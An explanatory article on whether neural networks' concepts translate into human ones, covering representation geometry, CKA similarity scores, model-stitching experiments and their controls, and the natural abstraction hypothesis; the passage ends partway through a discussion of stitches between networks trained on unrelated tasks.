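# Do AI concepts translate into human concepts? The evidence from model stitching

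## What would it mean for an AI's concepts to translate into ours?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns from examples to draw distinctions that no programmer wrote into it. A network trained on photographs learns to distinguish dogs from wolves, and one trained on text learns to distinguish the word "dog" from the word "molasses". A concept, in this sense, is a distinction that a network or a person draws and uses. It is hard to check whether a network's concept of a dog is the same as a person's, because nobody can directly compare the inside of a network with the inside of a head. Researchers have mostly compared networks with other networks instead. Their main experiment is model stitching, which joins the first part of one trained network to the last part of another. Drawing conclusions about people from such experiments requires a further argument, which could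 fail at several points.

### Layers, activations and features

A network computes in layers. For a photograph, the input is a long list of pixel brightnesses. The first layer takes weighted sums of those numbers and puts each sum through a simple nonlinear function. The results are the input to the second layer, and so on, until the last layer gives an answer, such as a score for each of a thousand labels. The weights start out as random numbers. Training adjusts them a little at a time so that the network gives fewer wrong answers.

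A network layer responds to a photograph with a list of numbers, called an activation, with one number for each artificial neuron in the layer. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, an activation of, say, 512 numbers fixes a point in a space of 512 dimensions, where distances and angles work as usual. The way a layer arranges all its inputs as points is its representation. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) gives an example from a language model, in which the point for "dog" lies fairly close to those for "pet", "bark" and "furry", and further from those for "Platonic" and "molasses".

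Directions in this space can also carry meaning. A feature is a direction that stands for one property of the input, and the activation's extent along that direction shows how strongly the property is present. If *a* is the activation and *d* is an arrow of length one in that direction, the strength of the feature is *a · d*. For example, *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) tested models that handle both text and images on new nouns, some of which the models had learned only from pictures. The points for these nouns moved towards the real nouns of the same grammatical number, singular or plural. The study measured this movement along a single direction calculated from the real nouns.

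The idea that networks represent concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. If it were exactly true, the arrow from "dog" to "dogs" would be parallel to the arrow from "cat" to "cats". According to *How are linear representations learned* (2026), real networks seldom reach that ideal, and the alignment can get worse as well as better during training. Treating concepts as directions is therefore a good approximation, but it will fit some concepts badly.

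### Why the raw numbers do not compare

Suppose someone trains the same network twice on the same data, from different random starts. Both copies recognise dogs equally well, but their activations for the same photograph of a dog look unrelated.

Some algebra shows why. A layer's activation is *a* = σ(*W₁x*), where *x* is the input, *W₁* is the table of weights and σ is the nonlinear function. The next layer starts by computing *W₂a*. Suppose *P* is a matrix that only reorders a list, and we replace *W₁* with *PW₁* and *W₂* with *W₂P⁻¹*. Because σ applies to each number separately, the activation becomes *Pa*, the same numbers in a different order. The next layer then computes *W₂P⁻¹Pa*, which equals *W₂a*, so the network's answers don't change. A layer of 512 neurons allows 512! such reorderings, a number with more than a thousand digits. Training scores only the answers, so it favours no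 particular ordering, and the one a network ends up with depends on its random starting weights. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, point out that plugging the first layers of one network straight into another fails even when the networks differ only in the order of their neurons.

Separately trained networks usually differ in more than the order of their coordinates. One network's whole cloud of points may be rotated or stretched relative to another's, and networks with different designs can also have different numbers of dimensions. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, gives the example of a Persian cat whose coordinates begin 0.82, −0.34, 0.91 in one model with 512 dimensions and −0.47, 0.65, −0.23 in another with 2,048.

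| Input | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| cat | (2, 2) | (−2, 2) |
| jellyfish | (0, −4) | (4, 0) |

B is A rotated by 90 degrees, so the distances within each network are the same: the dog is 1.4 units from the cat and 5.8 from the jellyfish. But A's dog is 4.5 units from B's dog and only 1.4 from B's jellyfish, so anyone comparing the raw coordinates would match the dog with the jellyfish. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) found much the same in a real network in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*. They repeatedly trained, from scratch, a network that compresses each picture of a handwritten digit to two numbers and then rebuilds the picture. The coordinates changed from run to run, but the distances between points stayed roughly constant.

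In the toy case, a short rule turns A's activations into B's: (*x*, *y*) becomes (−*y*, *x*). A researcher could work out the rule from the dog and the cat alone, but that would prove nothing, because in two dimensions some matrix maps almost any pair of points to any other pair. The jellyfish tests the rule because it wasn't used in the fitting, and the rule still puts it in the right place. Translating one system's concept into another's means mapping it by a simple rule that also holds for cases outside the fitting. *Social-JEPA* (2026), a study of models trained separately on different views of one environment, includes the same requirement in its definition of a match. An invertible matrix *W* must turn one model's activations into approximately the other's, and the researchers fit *W* on some pairs of activations and measure its accuracy on others.

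### Four things "the same concept" could mean

Even when a translation succeeds, people can disagree about what the two systems share. There are at least four possible claims, and people often slide from a weaker one to a stronger one.

In the weakest sense, an AI's concepts translate into ours if the same information is present in both systems. Researchers commonly check this by training a linear probe, a very simple classifier that tries to read some property, such as "there is a dog in this picture", off the activations. But a system can contain the information without having the concept. A photograph's raw pixels contain everything needed to tell a dog from a cat, and the photograph has no concept of a dog. Probes can also miss information that is present. Bansal and colleagues note that they do badly on a network's early layers, where the information isn't yet arranged so that a simple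 classifier can separate it.

A stronger claim is that both systems arrange the information in the same shape. Dogs would lie near cats and far from jellyfish in both, though finer relations may or may not agree. According to Quanta Magazine, one model may place "dog" nearer to "cat" and another nearer to "wolf". Scores such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1, measure how closely two representations agree in their pairwise similarities.

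A still stronger claim is that both systems use the information in the same way. A network might cluster dogs together without the cluster affecting its answers. If two networks use the information in the same way, the later layers of one should be able to take what the other has computed about a dog and reach the right answer, which is close to what stitching tests.

The most demanding claim is that a person can grasp the concept. Two networks could agree on information, shape and use and still share a distinction that no person has ever drawn. Even where a person recognises the concept, the match may hold only for ordinary cases. The LessWrong post *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) describes a well-known weakness of image classifiers. A classifier can label a picture of an apple correctly, then label it "toaster" once someone adds a carefully computed pattern of faint noise, even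 though a person still sees an apple.

The four claims are only roughly in order. Bansal and colleagues point out that adding a thousand random, useless coordinates to an activation lowers the CKA score, although the later layers could ignore the additions and work as before. Shared use is therefore possible even when shape differs. Similarity scores are evidence about shape, stitching is evidence about use, and only studies that include people in the comparison can provide evidence about grasp.

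Someone who oversees an AI model needs above all to understand its concepts, because more and more of the reasoning in advanced models takes place in activations without appearing in the text they write. Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, reports this trend in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe activations as "opaque to a human reader" in their raw numerical form. If the concepts in those activations have no human counterpart, a fluent English description could leave out what the overseer needed to know.

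### Snowflakes or happy families

Bansal and colleagues describe two extreme pictures, which they call cartoons, of how much separately trained networks have in common. In the "snowflakes" picture, networks that differ in random start, design or training task have entirely incompatible internals, even when they perform equally well. In the "Anna Karenina" picture, named after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike, all successful networks end up with roughly the same representations. Vision networks, for instance, would all contain curve detectors, and better networks would contain better ones.

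The Anna Karenina picture leads to two testable predictions. First, the internals of one good network should work in another without much loss of performance, however differently the two were trained. Second, the internals of a stronger network, trained with more data or for longer, should improve a weaker one. If the snowflakes picture is right, both attempts should fail.

Between these extremes, networks might share concepts like curves and dogs but differ on finer distinctions, or they might be similar only in their early layers. Both extremes describe only how networks compare with each other, not with people. Even if all good networks were alike, they could be alike in a way that is foreign to us.

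### The natural abstraction hypothesis

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) sets out a bolder hypothesis, which does include people. It is that very different learners will converge on certain concepts because the world itself favours them. The hypothesis consists of three claims.

The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it. A gear consists of an enormous number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox takes only one number, the angle through which the gear has turned. When balls bounce around in a closed box, chaos soon wipes out every trace of where each one started, leaving only the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box. "Far away" can also mean conceptually or causally separate, according to AISafety.info, a site that publishes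 introductions to AI safety.

Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of minds will learn and use roughly the same summaries. Wentworth treats abstractability and human-compatibility as questions to test by experiment, and convergence as partly a question for mathematical proof.

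Some of these claims could be true without the others. The world might abstract well, and machines might converge on its abstractions, while people use cruder or more parochial ones. People also differ in the abstractions they use. In the discussion under Wentworth's post, one commenter describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who steer between two islands by imagining a third and tracking its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought the third island was an emergency refuge, although it was sometimes wholly imaginary. Wentworth explains such cases by saying that minds need not all use every natural abstraction. People on a tropical island, for example, may have no concept of snow. But Wentworth holds that the available abstractions are approximately discrete, so two people who both have an intuitive notion of snow will not have slightly different notions of it.

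Another commenter distinguishes a "useful" from a "unique" version of the hypothesis. In the useful version, there are many useful ways to summarise the world, so an AI may settle on one that people do not use. A capable learner must end up with our way only if there is a single natural one, as the unique version claims, and the existence of rival schools within a science is evidence against that claim. The useful version could still be enough for an overseer, provided the list of candidate abstractions is short enough to search for the human ones.

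### From models to people

The experiments and the hypothesis together suggest an argument that runs from networks to people:

1. A simple rule maps separately trained models onto each other.
2. The cause of this is something about the world.
3. People are subject to the same cause.
4. So AI concepts translate into human ones.

Experiments can settle whether the mapping exists for particular models and concepts, but its cause is harder to establish. Two models trained on the same pictures may represent concepts similarly because both have learned the quirks of that collection. Similarity between models trained on different data is better evidence that the cause is the world the data describe. Similarity between an image model and a text model is better still, since they have little else in common. Quanta Magazine traces this reasoning to Minyoung Huh, Phillip Isola and colleagues at MIT,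 who argue that models are converging on one shared representation of reality, a claim they named the Platonic representation hypothesis.

Even so, most of these models have much else in common. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* compares them to sharks and dolphins, which have similar bodies because both have to move fast through water. Squid and octopuses hunt in the same water but look nothing like either, because they evolved without a backbone. On this view, networks may agree because similar learners face similar pressures, and the agreement could disappear if the design or training method changed. The essay *An Ontology of Representations* attributes the agreement to the data, arguing that current models converge on the human-scale world as human instruments and theories have already filtered it.

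That objection weakens the argument more than its conclusion. If models agree because they all learned from what people wrote and photographed, their concepts may well resemble human ones, because they got them from us. But the agreement would then no longer guarantee that other systems share our concepts. A model that learned mostly by trial and error, on problems no person had ever described, would not have this reason to share them.

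Comparing an AI's concepts with people's raises a further difficulty, because human concepts are shaped by more than the things they refer to. A commenter on Wentworth's post writes that a concept like "tree" plausibly depends mostly on trees, while "justice" probably depends a good deal on our innate social instincts and their evolutionary history. An AI exposed to the same world without those instincts might share our concept of a tree but not our concept of justice.

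A shared cause also does not guarantee that people already have every concept it leads to. Some ancient cultures had no number zero, though they lived in the same world we do. An AI might likewise have found natural abstractions that people have yet to invent. Zero turned out to be easy to teach, but the concepts of a more capable AI might not be, and we cannot find out by measuring agreement between models.

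## How does model stitching work, and what did it find?

Model stitching tests whether one trained network (the receiver) can use what another (the sender) has computed, once a simple map has converted it.

### The procedure

A stitching experiment has five steps:

1. Freeze both models, so that none of their weights can change.
2. Cut each model at a chosen layer, keeping the early layers of the sender and the late layers of the receiver.
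3. Insert a stitching layer at the join. This is usually an affine map, which multiplies the sender's activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector.
4. Train only the stitching layer.
5. Test the stitched network on inputs that played no part in the training, and compare its error with that of the intact receiver.

The difference between the two errors is the stitching penalty. Let *A* be the sender and *B* the receiver, both cut after layer ℓ, and let *L* be the error on the receiver's task. The definition that Bansal and colleagues use is then

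penalty = min *L*(*B*₍>ℓ₎ ∘ *s* ∘ *A*₍≤ℓ₎) − *L*(*B*),

where the minimum is over all the stitching layers *s* that the researcher allows, and the small circles chain functions together from right to left. If the intact receiver mislabels 8% of the test photographs and the stitched network mislabels 11%, the penalty is 3 points. At a penalty of zero, the receiver's late layers work as well with the sender's activations as with their own. A negative penalty means that they work better.

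Researchers can't try every allowed map, so they train one by gradient descent and hope it is close to the best. A high measured penalty can therefore mean that training went badly, even though a good map exists.

The toy networks A and B from the previous section show what the stitching layer does. In A the dog is at (3, 1), and B has the same arrangement of dog, cat and jellyfish rotated by 90 degrees. Suppose B's late layers output "jellyfish" whenever the first number is positive and "mammal" otherwise. If they receive A's coordinates for the dog directly, they output "jellyfish". A stitching layer that turns (*x*, *y*) into (−*y*, *x*) moves the dog to (−1, 3), so the late layers output "mammal".

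The map from (*x*, *y*) to (−*y*, 0) would also give the right answer for all three animals, although it puts none of the mammals where B would have put them. Researchers can choose whether to accept such a map. In task-loss matching, they train the stitching layer to make the stitched network's answers correct, so any map that gives the right answers is acceptable. In direct matching, they fit the layer to bring its output close to the receiver's own activations, and check the answers only afterwards.

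For image networks, the stitching layer is usually even more limited than a general affine map. An activation in such a network is a grid, with a separate list of numbers for each patch of the image. The stitching layer usually applies the same small matrix to every patch, so it can recombine the numbers within a patch but cannot move information between patches.

### Why the stitching layer must be weak

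If the stitching layer were itself a deep network, it could learn to recognise dogs from almost any input, including raw pixels. A low penalty would then be no evidence about the sender. Bansal and colleagues found this problem when they retrained all of the late layers instead of a single small one. The retrained networks could perform well even when the early layers had random weights.

More powerful connecting layers can join less similar models. *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching* (Traft, 2026) used nonlinear layers to join the lower layers of ResNet-50 to the upper layers of Swin-Tiny, an image classifier with a quite different design. The combined model was nearly as accurate as the originals. This is useful for building networks from parts of existing ones, but it is weaker evidence that the two models had anything in common, because the connecting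 layers may have done much of the processing themselves.

There is no single correct level of flexibility for the stitching map. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) fitted one layer's activations to another's using rotations, rotations with a uniform change of scale, and unrestricted affine maps. For every pair of layers, the fit improved as the maps became more flexible. This was inevitable, since each kind of map includes the one before it, but it means that whether two representations count as alike depends on which maps are allowed. Even affine maps may be too flexible, since they sometimes produce working stitches between models trained on unrelated tasks.

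Researchers can check how much the stitching layer contributes by using an untrained sender. A network with random weights has learned no concepts, so if it stitches as well as a trained one, the stitching layer or the receiver must be responsible. Bansal and colleagues ran this control and found a high penalty for late layers and a low one for early layers. Random early layers presumably preserve most of the information in the picture, and the receiver still has many layers left to process it. A low penalty is therefore weak evidence that two networks have learned the same things when the stitch is near the input, but much better evidence when it is near the output, where an untrained sender fails.

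### How stitching differs from CKA

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two representations without connecting them. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a measure for neural networks. The researcher runs the same inputs through both networks and subtracts each network's average activation from its activations. For each network, the researcher then makes a table of dot products between every pair of inputs, which shows which inputs lie in similar directions from the average. CKA is high when the two tables agree.

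Let *X* and *Y* hold the two networks' centred activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron. In its simplest, linear form,

CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The top of the fraction adds up the squared covariances between every neuron in one network and every neuron in the other, which turns out to be the same as multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up the results. The bottom scales the score so that it runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a representation or enlarging it uniformly doesn't change the score, so the toy networks A and B have a CKA of exactly 1.

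CKA is quick to compute and works well for some tasks, such as matching layers between networks. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a small image network from different random starts, then tested whether similarity scores could match each layer in one copy to the layer at the same depth in another. CKA found the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for a score based on linear regression and at most 15.1% for an older family of scores based on canonical correlation.

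But useless coordinates can lower the score a lot. Suppose a representation has two uncorrelated coordinates, each with a variance of 1, that contain everything the task requires. A second representation adds six coordinates of random noise, each also with a variance of 1. Each useful coordinate covaries only with its own copy, so the top of the fraction is 1 + 1 = 2. The bottom is √2 × √8 = 4, so CKA is 0.5. With a thousand noise coordinates instead of six, it would be about 0.04.

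Stitching, by contrast, can show no penalty in either direction. To go from eight coordinates to two, the stitching layer only needs a matrix that copies the useful pair and multiplies the rest by zero. This loses nothing the task requires, so the penalty is zero. To go from two coordinates to eight, the layer can fill the six empty places with zeros, and the receiver will work as before if its late layers ignore those places.

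Now suppose the six extra coordinates are useful because they record a dog's breed. If their variances and covariances are the same as before, CKA is still 0.5. The eight-coordinate network can still replace the two-coordinate one on a task that needs only the species, but the two-coordinate network cannot replace the larger one on a task that needs the breed. CKA can therefore have the same value whether or not two networks are interchangeable.

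High CKA can be misleading too. Bansal and colleagues point out that shuffling the positions of all the pixels leaves CKA unchanged, because rotations don't affect CKA and a reordering is a kind of rotation. But the shuffling destroys the picture's spatial structure, and a stitching layer that treats each patch separately cannot restore it.

CKA and stitching accuracy can also diverge in real networks. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) stitched a trained network to itself with a layer that at first changed nothing. They then trained that layer to lower the CKA between its output and the original activations while keeping the network's answers correct. CKA fell below 0.7, but accuracy barely changed. For comparison, when they stitched together separately trained networks of a similar design, the CKA between the stitched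 activations and the receiving network's own averaged 0.92.

Almudévar and Ortega looked for the pattern on a larger scale, with 58 image classifiers and 12,459 comparisons between layers. When each of two representations could be reconstructed almost perfectly from the other, stitching almost always worked. Stitching also worked in many cases where the reconstruction was poor. So, at least among these networks, similar shape is enough for shared use but isn't required for it. All the classifiers learned from labelled pictures, and the comparisons paired only networks of the same broad type.

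### Why stitching has a direction

Unlike CKA, which is symmetric, stitching can give a completely different result when the sender and receiver are swapped, because no stitching layer can recover information that the sender has discarded. For example, a network's intermediate layers turn its early activations into its late ones, but the reverse may be impossible. Once the network has identified a dog in a picture, its late activations may no longer encode the grass behind the dog.

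Almudévar and Ortega trained stitches in both directions for each pair. Most often the two directions gave similar results, but for many pairs the difference was large. They recommend testing both and taking the worse score. A good stitch in one direction shows only that the sender has the distinctions the receiver needs for that task. The sender may have other distinctions that the receiver lacks.

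The result also depends on the task. Almudévar and Ortega used a set of photographs with 100 detailed labels that fall into 20 broader groups. With rare exceptions, which they attribute to training noise, pairs of networks were at least as interchangeable for the broad groups as for the detailed labels. Two networks may well separate fish from other things in similar ways but distinguish between kinds of fish differently.

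### The first stitched networks

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced stitching layers in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, and called the resulting networks "Franken-CNNs" (a CNN, or convolutional neural network, was the standard design for image networks at the time). Their receiver was AlexNet, a well-known classifier that sorts ImageNet photographs into a thousand categories. They replaced its early layers with those of three other networks. One was also trained on ImageNet, one on photographs of places, and one on a mixture of the two.

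Connecting the layers directly gave an error above 99%, about the same as random guessing. Adding a trained stitching layer reduced the error to the levels below, compared with 43% for the intact AlexNet.

| Layers replaced | Sender trained on ImageNet | Sender trained on both | Sender trained on places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 1–2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 1–3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
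| 1–4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 1–5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

The first layer was fully interchangeable, whatever the sender had been trained on, but this proves little because untrained early layers also do well in the later control. With all five layers replaced, the penalty was 7 points for the sender trained on ImageNet and 22 points for the one trained on places. Deeper layers seem to depend more on what a network has been trained to recognise, though even the worst of these hybrids did far better than chance.

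Csiszárik and colleagues asked whether networks match when only their random starting weights differ. They used three convolutional designs. Two were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories, and the third was trained to recognise 40 attributes of celebrities' faces. With task-loss matching, a single affine layer usually brought the stitched network close to the receiver's accuracy, and wider networks matched better. The worst result came from stitching after the first layer of a 20-layer network, which kept 80% of the receiver's accuracy.

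Direct matching did worse. It did fairly well at many layers but failed altogether at several. This fits the toy example, where a map could give the right answers without reproducing the receiver's activations. Direct matching mainly fits the directions in which activations vary most, and Csiszárik and colleagues found that these are not always the ones that matter most for the answer.

They also tested whether the neurons of two networks match one to one, as they would if training had only shuffled their order. The stitching matrix would then need only one nonzero entry per neuron. With 64 neurons on each side, for example, that is 64 of 4,096 entries, so more than 98% could be zero. When they pushed more entries to zero, the accuracy of direct matching dropped sharply once about 80 to 90% of them were zero. Task-loss matching stayed accurate with more zeros, but it eventually lost accuracy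 too. The networks shared information, but each had spread it over its neurons in a different way.

### Testing the two predictions

Bansal and colleagues tested the two predictions of the Anna Karenina picture, that good networks should be interchangeable and that better networks should improve weaker ones.

The first experiments used pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They covered several convolutional designs and a vision transformer, a newer design that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. On CIFAR-10, the pairs could be stitched at every layer with a penalty of at most about 3 points. Networks trained on separate sets of pictures gave a similar result.

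A harder test compared supervised networks, which learn from labelled pictures, with self-supervised ones, which learn from pictures alone. The self-supervised networks used labels only to train a simple classifier at the end. Even so, their early layers could replace those of a supervised network at any depth, with a penalty of at most about 5 points on ImageNet. In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, the penalty never exceeded 3 points, while CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer. Someone looking only at CKA might have concluded that the two kinds of training produce quite different concepts.

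Bansal and colleagues also trained some networks only to tell animals from objects, and others with 10%, 50% or 100% of the labels replaced by random ones. Except when all the labels were random, the first half of the layers still worked as well as those of a normal network, but the later layers did not. Much of what the early layers learn thus seems to come from the pictures and to depend little on the labels.

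To test whether better representations help weaker receivers, they trained networks on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 pictures and used the 10,000-picture network as the receiver. Replacing its early layers with those from the 25,000-picture network lowered its error, so the penalty was negative. Early layers from networks that were wider or trained for longer also lowered the error. The middle layers gained most from extra data, while the first few were nearly as good with 5,000 pictures as with 25,000.

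The stronger network seems to have learned a better version of what the weaker one learned. The two could instead have relied on different clues. As Bansal and colleagues point out, a network that has seen few pictures might use simple clues such as a patch of sky, while one that has seen many might use details like a furry ear. The weaker network's late layers might then have been unable to use the stronger one's activations. CKA cannot show that one representation is better than another, so it could not have revealed the improvement. Between the networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 pictures, its score fell as low as 0 at some layers.

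These results are strong evidence against the snowflakes picture, but they cover a narrow range of networks, since most pairs had the same design and learned from the same images.

### Large models trained on different data

Researchers have since stitched language models, as in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), and large general-purpose image models. In *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied several image models trained on different data and in different ways. DINOv2 learned from about 142 million pictures without any text. CLIP learned to match about 400 million pictures from the web with their captions, and SigLIP 2 also learned from pictures paired with text. The main test was to sort satellite photographs into 62 categories, such as airfields and hospitals.

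At first, stitches near the input failed. With DINOv2 as the sender, SigLIP 2 as the receiver and a cut after layer 2 of 24, task-loss matching reached 25.1% accuracy. With a simple classifier on top, the intact DINOv2 scored 46.7% and the intact SigLIP 2 scored 53.5%.

Mai and colleagues attributed the poor result to the training rather than to the two models processing pictures in incompatible ways. Gradient descent adjusts the stitching layer using a signal that starts from the final answer, and after a cut at layer 2 that signal has to travel back through 22 frozen layers. Direct matching at the cut avoids this problem, but the frozen layers can amplify small mismatches into large ones by the end of the network.

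Their remedy first trains the stitching layer, without labels, so that the stitched network's final activations, just before the answer, match those of the intact receiver. It then continues with ordinary task-loss matching. Accuracy rose from 25.1% to 51.7% at layer 2 and from 62.3% to 68.0% at layer 14. The models had not changed, so much of the original penalty had come from the training method.

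### The self-stitch control

At deeper layers the stitched networks scored around 70%, far above either intact model. But this comparison is unfair because the stitching layer was trained on these satellite photographs, while DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 had no special training on them. The stitching layer might have learned the task by itself, in which case the high score would have little to do with whether the two models are compatible.

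Mai and colleagues checked this by stitching each model to itself, with the same kind of layer at the same depth, trained in the same way on the same pictures. The self-stitched model therefore also gets any benefit that an extra trained layer provides on its own. The accuracies on satellite photographs were as follows.

| Sender → receiver | Cut at layer 14 | Cut at layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 → DINOv2 | 59.7% | 69.9% |
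| SigLIP 2 → SigLIP 2 | 62.0% | 68.9% |
| CLIP → CLIP | 63.1% | 60.7% |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP 2 | 68.0% | 71.8% |
| SigLIP 2 → DINOv2 | 69.6% | 72.2% |
| DINOv2 → CLIP | 68.1% | 71.9% |
| CLIP → DINOv2 | 65.8% | 64.0% |

The control was needed because the added layer accounted for most of the gain at layer 22. Adding a trained layer to DINOv2 alone raised its accuracy from 46.7% to 69.9%, and stitching SigLIP 2 into DINOv2 added another 2.3 points, or 37 of the 1,612 test pictures. At layer 14, the stitches between DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 beat both self-stitched models by at least 6 points. An extra layer that had just learned the task would not explain that advantage, and Mai and colleagues conclude that the stitched network combines different strengths of the two models.

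The control is less convincing for early cuts, and beating it there shows little. With a cut at layer 6, self-stitched DINOv2 scored 41.5%, which is worse than DINOv2 with no extra layer. A layer that passed its input through unchanged would have done better, so the training evidently did not find a good solution.

CLIP was the weakest of these models on the satellite photographs, and accuracy depended on whether it was the sender or the receiver. With DINOv2 as the sender and CLIP as the receiver at layer 22, accuracy was 71.9%. Reversing the roles lowered it to 64.0%, well below that of self-stitched DINOv2. Mai and colleagues suggest that a weak sender discards details that even a strong receiver cannot restore.

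Most of these stitches used a small two-layer network with a nonlinear step, which is more powerful than the affine maps of the earlier studies. From layer 6 onwards, a linear layer came within about 4 points of the nonlinear network. At layer 2, with DINOv2 as the sender and SigLIP 2 as the receiver, the linear layer reached only 26.1%, against 51.7% for the nonlinear network, so the experiment did not find a simple rule for translating early layers in that direction. In the opposite direction, the linear layer did nearly as well as the nonlinear network, at 50.3% against 53.8%.

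A translation must also work on inputs it wasn't fitted to, and the evidence for this is better. Mai and colleagues trained stitching layers at layer 22 on 1.1 million general images, again by matching the receiver's final activations, then tested them on satellite photographs with only a simple classifier added on top. With DINOv2 as the sender and SigLIP 2 as the receiver, accuracy was 53.8%, compared with 54.7% for a stitching layer fitted to the satellite photographs. On pictures of moths and butterflies, the general layer did slightly better than one fitted to those pictures. At this depth, the map between the two models was not specific to the images used to fit it.

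## Does a successful stitch show that two models share concepts?

A low stitching penalty is good evidence of shared concepts only if models with different concepts usually fail to stitch. Researchers have tested this by trying stitches that should fail, such as joining a network that recognises colours to one that recognises the shapes of digits. Many of these stitches work, so a low penalty is much weaker evidence of shared concepts than it first seemed.

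### Distant layers that fit together

The first stitching experiments mostly joined layers at the same depth. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) tried every combination of depths. They trained 16 small convolutional networks, with 10 to 18 layers each, on the ten categories of CIFAR-10, then stitched every ordered pair. They expected each sender layer to fit only one or two receiver layers at about the same depth because, on the usual view, networks lose detail from layer to layer.

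Each sender layer worked with almost every receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier. Activations from near the end of one network could replace those from near the start of another, and accuracy stayed close to 90%. Stitches from early layers into much later ones were far less accurate.

Hernandez and colleagues offer two explanations. A late layer may retain little besides the picture's category, which is all the receiver needs to answer correctly. Or the stitching layer may produce activations that the receiver would never compute itself but that still trigger the right answer, which they call the "hacking" hypothesis. To test the second explanation, they measured how far the output of task-loss matching was from the receiver's own activations. It was usually further away than the output of a stitching layer trained to imitate those activations, but not by the many orders of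 magnitude they had predicted, so the test was inconclusive.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found better evidence for the hacking hypothesis. They first checked whether each similarity measure scored a layer as more similar to itself than to any other layer in the same network, as any such measure ought to. They trained ten copies of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ten of a small vision transformer, and stitched every pair of layers within each copy. Task-loss matching passed the check in only 63.75% of cases for ResNet-18 and 24.17% for the transformer. CKA, direct matching and the other scores they tried passed every time.

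Some of these failures may be near-ties, since many of the stitched networks were about equally accurate. Even so, a score is a poor measure of similarity between layers if it is as high for distant layers as for identical ones.

Balogh and Jelasity then trained a detector for each layer to distinguish its normal activations from those it produces for unrelated pictures. Most of these detectors could separate the output of task-loss matching from normal activations almost perfectly, even though most of the stitched networks were very accurate. This happened even with some layers stitched to themselves, where the stitching layer initially changed nothing, so training must have moved the activations away from normal. The two explanations are therefore compatible, because a late layer can supply the category while the stitching layer encodes it in a form that the receiver would never produce.

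*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that other experiments that alter a network's activations also often produce unusual ones. An unusual activation therefore doesn't prove that two layers have nothing in common, but it makes a right answer weak evidence that the receiver processed the input in its usual way.

### Colour, noise and birdsong

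Two networks can give the same right answer for different reasons. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built such networks on purpose. They put handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with one colour for each digit, so every 0 was on red, every 1 on green, and so on. A network can label these pictures by shape or by colour. To control which one a network used, they trained one to recognise digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, so it could rely only on shape. They trained a second to name the background colour and ignore the digit, and a third to name the colour of plain patches with no digit.

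The shape network was the receiver. On the pictures in which colour and digit go together, it scored 97.8% when intact and 99.9% with its earliest layers replaced by those of either colour network. The penalty was negative, so by the usual standard a network that had learned only colours was fully compatible with one that had learned only shapes.

The colour networks might still have passed on information about shape without using it themselves. Smith and colleagues ruled this out by removing the digits. They used a sender trained on colour patches and a receiver trained on ordinary greyscale digits, and they trained and tested the stitching layer only on colour patches. The stitched network was 100% accurate at every cut, compared with 99.0% for the intact receiver on greyscale digits.

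They then tried stitching without a sender. They picked a random point in activation space for each of ten classes, scattered thousands of points around each one, and fed these through a stitching layer into the shape network. This worked too. They repeated it with a thousand random clusters and a standard ImageNet classifier, and tried several stitches between networks trained on different tasks. In the table below, cut 1 is nearest the input and cut 6 comes just before the final classification layer.

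| Sender → receiver | Cut 1 | Cut 2 | Cut 3 | Cut 4 | Cut 5 | Cut 6 | Intact receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random clusters → ImageNet | 4.8% | 4.1% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet → birdsong | 15.4% | 19.0% | 25.0% | 46.2% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet → stylised | 58.4% | 58.6% | 61.5% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylised → ImageNet | 10.6% | 11.2% | 17.6% | 30.3% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

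The birdsong network identifies ten kinds of bird from pictures of their recorded songs. For that stitch, Smith and colleagues used photographs from ten ImageNet categories and assigned each category to a bird. The stylised network learned from ImageNet pictures with scrambled textures, which forced it to rely on shape, while ordinary ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture.

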